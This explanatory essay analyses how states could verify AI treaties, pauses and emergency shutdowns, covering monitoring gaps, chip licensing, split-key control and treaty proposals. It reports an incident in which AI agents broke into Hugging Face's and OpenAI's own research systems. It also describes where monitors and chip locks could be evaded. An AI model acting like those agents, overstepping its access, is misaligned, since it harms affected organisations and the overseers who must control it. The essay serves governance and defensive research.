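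OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For 22 days, other companies and governments could have believed that the pause was still in force. The length of the pause is also unclear. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from the incident on 20 September. According to Condon, however, the company decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday, 25 September, so the wider pause would have lasted only about six days.

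METR and Redwood Research, which had analyzed the Hugging Face break-in, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but were always accompanied and used devices that never left the building. They examined the monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July. Neither this article nor CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* mentions them checking the pause.

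METR and Redwood estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only 75 to 94 percent of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If it still had such gaps in September, OpenAI could not have confirmed from the monitoring records alone that all tool use by its best models had stopped. The company had been expanding the system, so coverage may have improved by then. OpenAI also said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report, which OpenAI had the right to redact.

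The announcements are probably true. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop agents that had compromised its research systems, and it admitted to "great cost and delays". But a rival that paused training in return would have relied almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

### What proof would have required

To prove a two-week pause to a rival, a developer could take four steps:

1. Before the pause, it declares which runs will stop, which chips they use and when the pause will begin and end.
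2. When each run stops, it sends the verifier a commitment to the latest checkpoint and to the data that come next.
3. During the pause, the verifier checks what the chips are doing, through the same commitments, reruns and power readings that it would use for any other declared work.
4. When training restarts, a neutral data center replays the first few steps from the checkpoint.

The declared run has to continue from the old weights, so the fourth step would expose a developer that had secretly continued the run and then used the improved weights instead. It would not expose a separate copy trained on hidden chips, or stop the developer from using what it had learned from that copy to improve the declared run.

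OpenAI's other promises would have needed different proof. To show that the most capable models had stopped using tools, it would have needed complete records of their commands, or inspectors at every cluster that could run the models. Because it also promised never to resume training the model involved in the September incident, a verifier would have to keep checking for further training of those weights for as long as anyone might want to use them.

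It is easier to test how fast a developer can stop a system. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, its teams should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. It isn't clear that the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, but the episode is a good reason to test a shutdown procedure before relying on it. Foreign inspectors could watch and time such a test on a harmless run.

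### A shared power to shut systems down

If State A refused or failed to stop its system, State B would want a way to stop it from outside, perhaps one that several states control together. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could misuse a mechanism that disables dangerous AI to gain an advantage in war or industrial competition. But if a small group of states can veto its use, they argue, it may almost never operate. They compare this with the UN Security Council, which rarely acts on questions of war and peace because each permanent member has a veto.

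Suppose five states share the power and vote independently. Each backs a justified shutdown with probability 0.8 and a wrongful one, such as an attempt to cripple a rival's economy, with probability 0.1. If the rule requires k votes, the chance that a shutdown passes is the sum, for every number of votes i from k to 5, of

C(5, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ,

where p is 0.8 or 0.1 and C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of five.

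| Votes required | Justified shutdown passes | Wrongful shutdown passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Unanimity almost rules out misuse but blocks two of every three justified shutdowns. Requiring three votes looks like a good compromise, although the best rule depends on how often each kind of proposal comes up and how harmful each mistake is. Suppose there are one justified proposal and ten wrongful ones in a decade. With three votes, the states miss the justified shutdown 6 percent of the time and carry out 0.086 wrongful ones on average, compared with 26 percent and 0.005 with four votes. Requiring four votes is better only if a wrongful shutdown is more than about two and a half times as harmful as a missed emergency.

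In a real crisis the votes would not be independent, because the governments would probably all be reading the same few reports, perhaps from the state where the incident began. Suppose each government still backs a wrongful shutdown 10 percent of the time, but in half of those cases forged evidence has fooled all five at once. A wrongful shutdown then passes about 5 percent of the time, whether the rule requires three votes or five. Requiring unanimity gives almost no extra protection, because the fifth government has no information that the other four lack.

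Alliances also change these probabilities. If three allies always vote together and the other two states also vote together, the three allies decide every majority vote. A justified shutdown then passes 80 percent of the time instead of 94 percent, and a wrongful one passes 10 percent of the time instead of 0.9 percent. Under unanimity, the two groups agree on a justified shutdown 64 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as five independent states would. The smaller group would have good reason to reject majority rule.

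Finally, the state that owns the system also votes. If it always opposes shutting down its own AI, a unanimity rule never succeeds, even when the danger is obvious. A three-of-five rule still succeeds 82 percent of the time, because three of the other four states can outvote the owner. But the owner must have agreed in advance that others may overrule it, and the permanent members of the Security Council have kept their vetoes to avoid being overruled.

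Harack and colleagues conclude that states may need mechanisms that are harder to misuse. A halt that ends after 48 hours unless the states vote again would reduce the harm from a wrongful shutdown, making a majority rule easier to accept. It would do little to reassure a government that fears an attack during those 48 hours. Exempting chips that run hospitals or air defenses from the halt would ease that fear, but the owner could then move the dangerous system onto the exempt chips.

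### Chip licenses and split keys

A shutdown order has to reach the chips, and their owner may block it. Licenses that expire could avoid this problem. Each chip would run only while it held a valid license, a short file, signed by the issuer, that names the chip and an expiry date. The issuer could stop the chip by not renewing its license. Harack and colleagues note that licensing can move verification and enforcement to before a computation takes place, so the owner would get a license only after showing that its plans were acceptable.

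Shorter licenses allow a faster response. If licenses last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates, withholding renewals stops only a tenth of the chips within three days, which is how long OpenAI's agents took to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems. With one-day licenses, withholding renewals would stop every chip within a day. But a day-long failure at the issuer would also stop every chip, including those in hospitals.

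Licenses also reverse the effect of a veto. If all five states must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, and a wrongful shutdown succeeds 41 percent of the time in the example above. If only three must sign, a shutdown takes three refusals. When the states can't agree or can't reach each other, the chips keep running under a shutdown-order system but stop under a licensing system, so the states have to decide which outcome they want.

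Inspectors could test the lock by trying to run a calculation on a random sample of chips whose licenses have expired. A government with physical possession of the chips might still find a way around the lock, for instance by stopping a chip's clock so that its license never expires. The license could instead permit a fixed number of operations, which the chip would count, but the government could save unused operations for later. Chips made without the lock would need some other control.

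Split-key control would prevent any single state from issuing licenses or shutdown orders. A method from cryptography divides the secret signing key into five shares, any three of which are enough to use it. Take the curve

y = s + ax + bx²,

where s is the key and a and b are random numbers. Each state receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the whole curve, including its value at x = 0, which is s. Two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two states acting together learn nothing about the key. Working systems do this arithmetic with remainders, and some let three states sign a message without ever assembling the key in one place. The states would also need to generate the key jointly, because whoever drew the curve alone would know s.

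A split key stops any single member from breaking the voting rule, and everyone can check the resulting signature. It doesn't help members judge whether an emergency is real, so three governments convinced by forged evidence will still sign.

Representative Bill Foster's planned bill would instead require each advanced processor to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae. That account leaves out who would issue the licenses and whether they would expire. If an American agency alone issued them, the law might work well against smugglers, but a foreign government would see it as the weapon in Harack and colleagues' dilemma. Such a government would probably accept the chips only if a treaty provided for a jointly held key.

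### Plans and exercises

Researchers have published several plans for responding to an AI that escapes human control, most of them for a single government or company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to such threats, drawing on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. RAND, an American research organization, later published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Among other things, the report advises governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

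*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause dozens of deaths or more, or billions of dollars in damage. This is consistent with both the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53. Chinese and American officials could therefore start from a scale that already exists in both countries, though they would still need to agree on which early signs justify a shutdown.

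RAND has also rehearsed such crises. According to RAND, players in its "Day After" exercises act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. Rich Girven reports that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in a scenario called Robot Insurgency gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a biological scenario, lists monitoring of proliferation among the proposed capabilities. This is closer to verification, but its purpose is to find a threat, not to prove that somebody has ended it.

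Other exercises involved more countries or more ambiguous scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. This uncertainty is relevant to verification because a government that suspects sabotage will want more than assurances by phone before it believes that the danger is over.

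None of these exercises appears to have tested whether one state can verify another's emergency response. In the RAND and European designs, all the players are ministers or advisers of one government, so none has to convince a rival that a system is off. An exercise for treaty negotiators would be more useful if it put two governments in separate rooms. One would announce a halt, and the organizers would secretly instruct it to cheat in half of the sessions. The other would use the agreed evidence to decide whether to end its own emergency measures. If its players detected cheating no better than chance, the negotiators would know not to rely on that evidence.

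## How soon could the missing verification be built?

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Four months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a treaty built on such rules and said the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on both documents, so they probably disagree mostly about how much intrusion states would accept, rather than about what the technology can do.

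### A treaty that could start now

Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at every kind of thinking, could cause human extinction. They want to stop its development until researchers know how to make it safe. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would make it illegal to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

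The member states would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how such a site could work. At first, inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips, backed by cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If these checks leave doubt about some chips, the operator switches them off and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. As a last resort, the authorities shut down the whole site.

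Because inspectors can insist on a shutdown, the draft treaty needs little new technology. Suppose state B has 10,000 chips and won't explain what 500 of them are doing, because its army uses them. Under the treaty, B would have to either explain the work or shut down the 500 chips. Harack and colleagues instead assume that B must be able to keep the work secret. State A would then need a tool that confirms compliance without showing it the work, and nobody has finished building one.

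Scher and colleagues admit that their verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the danger so great. Suppose a government rates the loss of its secrets as 5 points of harm and a catastrophe as 1,000. It should accept the inspections if it thinks the treaty lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength would refuse the same inspections, however much the cameras improved.

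### Would it find the hidden chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into three tasks: controlling what happens in monitored sites, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding undeclared chips. They expect known methods to be enough for the first two, though they mostly assume this rather than test it, and they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding undeclared chips, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

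Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but the facilities it identified house only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so governments with inspectors and intelligence services could surely find many more. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

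Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and might miss smaller ones. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at the treaty's upper limit takes

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

A hidden site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size satellites reliably detect, could therefore reach the limit in a month. At the lower limit of 10²² operations, ten chips would be enough. Verifiers would have to find such sites through sales records, informants and whistleblowers, and a site with ten chips needs very few employees who could report it.

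If tracking new chips works, states have to find hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. This would still take time. At eight chips to a server, 20.2 million chips fill about 2.5 million servers, which 100 teams could register in about 250 working days if each team registered 100 a day. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the treaty in stages, and governments would have to decide how unregistered chips may be used in the meantime.

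The treaty also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. States would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods, but a small loyal team could break the ban without using many chips. If the team found a much better way to train models, the limits on training would allow more dangerous models than intended. The claim that the technical means are sufficient is therefore plausible for declared chips, if governments accept the inspectors, but unproven for hidden chips and secret research.

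### What researchers still have to build

A scheme that protects secrets needs more equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into four claims that a verifier has to confirm.

| Claim to confirm | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work took place as described | Successful reruns in experiments, and a pilot system under construction | Tests for files designed to fool a partial rerun |
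| That work follows the rules | A pilot of confidential safety tests | Better tests, and computers that both sides trust to run them |
| The declared chips did nothing else | Power sensors tried on single chips | Estimates of how efficiently each job could run, and sensors suited to data centers |
| There are no undeclared chips | Satellites, intelligence and sales records | A reliable way to find small sites |

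A state that wants to cheat will choose the claim that is easiest to fake. If the verifier would catch 95 percent of violations of three claims but only 20 percent of violations of the fourth, its chance of catching that state is about 20 percent. Raising the detection rate for the other three to 99 percent would hardly help. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, for example, addresses only the first and third rows of the table, so even with a perfect version, a verifier would still need other methods for the rest.

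How soon the equipment could be ready depends mainly on whether it goes inside the chip. A small engineering team could probably build a demonstration version of the *Fingerprinting* device in months. States would then have to inspect, manufacture and install many of these devices, but could attach them to chips already in use.

New functions inside the chip, such as a meter that counts its calculations, would take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that they would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies started at the beginning of 2027, the full five and a half to eight years would end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

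Security circuits would take time to design and protect from tampering, and new chips containing them would take time to spread. The circuits would need little space. One design would put 10,000 of them on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

Verification that is ready in five years therefore can't depend on such new chips. It has to rely mainly on equipment that owners can add to their existing chips, such as the network devices in Harack and colleagues' scheme. On these timetables their estimate is reasonable, but it leaves little room for delay.

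Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a determined state could probably get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The paper outlines a plausible solution to every problem it identifies, but many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against serious attacks.

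Some of this work has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps with the rerun method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory is empty. The startup Lucid Computing has put verification equipment on H100 servers, which a government-funded team attacks. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing private data.

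Lucid's project may be the most informative, since many verification methods look good until somebody competent tries to defeat them. All three projects are small, however. A rack holds a few dozen chips, and a treaty would have to cover millions. No government has announced a neutral data center or a program to equip its own data centers for foreign verification. The rating after five years assumes serious effort throughout, so the five years should be counted from when that effort begins, not from July 2025, when the rating was made. If governments began in earnest in early 2027, five years would end in early 2032.

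The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*, and at that rate it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. The paper warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may be ending. Verifiers could then have good devices but no complete list of the chips to attach them to. To save time, the paper recommends hardware that reveals tampering over hardware that prevents it, a standard that inspectors of nuclear sites also accept.

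### When better monitoring reveals more

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that better technology may not be enough to solve the problem, because improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Suppose country A asks for more detailed records to be sure that country B complies. Those records expose more of B's secrets, so B hides some of the detail. A then remains unsure whether B complies, and opponents of the treaty within A use that uncertainty to demand still more records. Better AI tools help A find violations, but they also help A learn other things from the same data.

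Even dull data can be revealing. Frequent confirmations that a laboratory has complied might show how often it starts experiments, and a list of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. A could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. It could also keep the data and analyze them again in ten years with better tools, so B has to consider what A might learn later as well as now.

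War on the Rocks compares this with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year. That dispute was about how much uncertainty each government would accept, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. On this view, an AI treaty could fail in the same way even if engineers deliver every device they have promised.

But technology also affects how many inspections a government needs. Suppose instruments leave 100 tremors a year unexplained, one of which is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven have a 7 percent chance. If better instruments leave only ten tremors unexplained, three inspections have a 30 percent chance. The United States could then have accepted the Soviet number, three, and still had far more assurance than seven inspections would have given it with the older instruments.

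Similarly, in AI verification, a power monitor with fewer false alarms would mean fewer visits to the data center and requests for records. The argument in War on the Rocks is therefore strongest against tools that collect more data and much weaker against tools that draw more reliable conclusions from data the verifier already has. Agreements could also limit what the verifier receives. For instance, reports on a fixed schedule would reveal nothing about when experiments start.

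The article recommends "filterability", meaning that B can check what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. A neutral data center that releases only verdicts is an attempt to provide this. According to War on the Rocks, it is conjecture whether such a system could work against a government. Only tests like Lucid's, but with much stronger attackers, could show whether it can.

Progress of this kind was slow for nuclear tests. Amodo cites two projects as models. Project Vela was an American research program on detecting explosions, and in the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The joint experiment took place in 1988, 25 years after the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

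### Agreements that only promise early warning

In 1963, negotiators banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This let them reach a treaty without waiting for better instruments. States could likewise start with a more limited AI agreement.

War on the Rocks describes an arrangement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Each could train whatever it liked, but any run above an agreed size would be illegal unless the state declared it and allowed monitoring. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither state would have to slow down, and each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

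Whether such a deal holds depends on how tempting a secret run is. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let g be the yearly gain from undetected cheating and b the yearly loss once cooperation ends. With δ again the chance that the relationship lasts another year, compliance pays if the yearly chance of discovery is at least

[(1 − δ)/δ] × (g/b).

The earlier example, with δ at 0.9, g at 1 and b at 2, required about a 6 percent chance of detection. If an early-warning deal is just as valuable but a secret run brings only half as much, about 3 percent is enough. But if a state expects a secret run to give it a lasting lead worth 20 points a year, the required chance is 111 percent, so no verification could deter it from cheating. War on the Rocks reaches the same conclusion without the mathematics, arguing that the leading state has no reason to give warning if it believes a temporary lead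 will become permanent.

A warning agreement could also set its limit much higher than a ban would, which would make it easier to verify because smaller runs wouldn't count. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or a month on 100,000 chips. A single site of that size draws around 100 megawatts, ten times the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site. A state might still spread the run over 100 small sites. And if algorithms keep improving, models trained below the limit would gradually become more capable, so the limit would have to be lowered over time and verifiers would again have to search for small sites.

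This kind of early warning covers planned work, whereas the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would report problems only after they had happened. By then, the hardest part of preparing for an emergency is already over.

### Why emergencies stay at "maybe"

Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify data center rules after five years, but they rate emergency detection and response only a "maybe" by then. An emergency system needs the same access to computations, and it also has to work quickly, raise alarms at the right level and give someone the authority to act.

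A verifier of ordinary rules can spend weeks rerunning a suspicious job in a neutral data center, but in an emergency it may have only hours. Nuclear inspectors can time their visits based on a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Engineers designing an emergency detector therefore don't know how fast it has to be.

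Faster detectors would also not make governments take each other's calls. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

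The alarm level is harder to settle than a training limit. Two governments can agree on a limit of 10²⁴ operations and count them, but to set an alarm level they must judge what is dangerous, with few real emergencies to learn from. To be 95 percent confident that a detector misses fewer than one emergency in 20, its designers would need about 59 successes in a row. They can run that many drills, but there will hopefully be fewer than 59 real emergencies in five years of AI development.

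Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government has institutions that combine the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. Each government would have to fix this before the two could share decisions. They would then still have to choose between a shutdown power that one state can misuse and one that any state can veto. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, partly so that it could decide quickly, but each would presumably still have to consent to a shutdown of its own systems.

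Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favor hardware that acts automatically. A secure processor next to each AI chip would check the chip's work and block whatever the agreed rules forbid, and an agreed number of states could update the rules together. This might be fast enough in an emergency, but someone has to write the relevant rule beforehand, so the processor could fail to block a danger nobody foresaw. If the processor has to come with new chips, it might also become widespread only after the five years are over.

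If the problems of speed, alarm levels and authority each had an independent 70 percent chance of being solved within five years, the chance of solving all three would be 34 percent. The true odds may be better, because a government determined enough to solve one would probably work hard on the others. Solving all three in that time still seems possible but uncertain. Money for engineers would mostly help with speed.

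### Who is asking for it?

People inside the AI industry have pressed for verification. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government, in a letter of 28 July 2026, to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo builds such tools and would benefit from government funding, but the signatories were asking for something that would slow their own employers, among others.

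ANI reported that Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI promised to match this. Evaluators who stay for months could notice far more than visitors who see a monitoring system for a few weeks. Whether a foreign government could rely on them would depend heavily on whom they work for and whether the company can edit their reports, as OpenAI could when METR and Redwood Research reviewed its monitoring. A Chinese official has little reason to rely on an American evaluator invited by an American company.

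American and Chinese security experts made proposals the same month, before the summit in Washington. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted to forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also proposed a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times, neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

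Each side could easily verify the hotline by calling to see whether anyone answers. The bans would be harder to verify, because the victim of a cyberattack can't see whether a person or a program started it. Jiang's common definition would help with the bans only by making clear what a verifier should look for.

Official ambitions are smaller. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the government dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and argues that its next phase cannot deliver even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Leaving them out avoids one of the most bitter disputes between the two countries, but it also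 makes the talks an unlikely place to negotiate a common chip registry, which both the draft treaty and an early-warning agreement would need.

Researchers can prepare without waiting for diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) compares verification through oversight, technical proof and the computing infrastructure itself, and considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Developing them jointly could save years. If American firms perfect a network tap on their own, Chinese engineers will have to take it apart and search it for hidden functions before their government relies on it, and they may prefer to design another. Engineers from both countries could do much of that inspection while building the prototype together.
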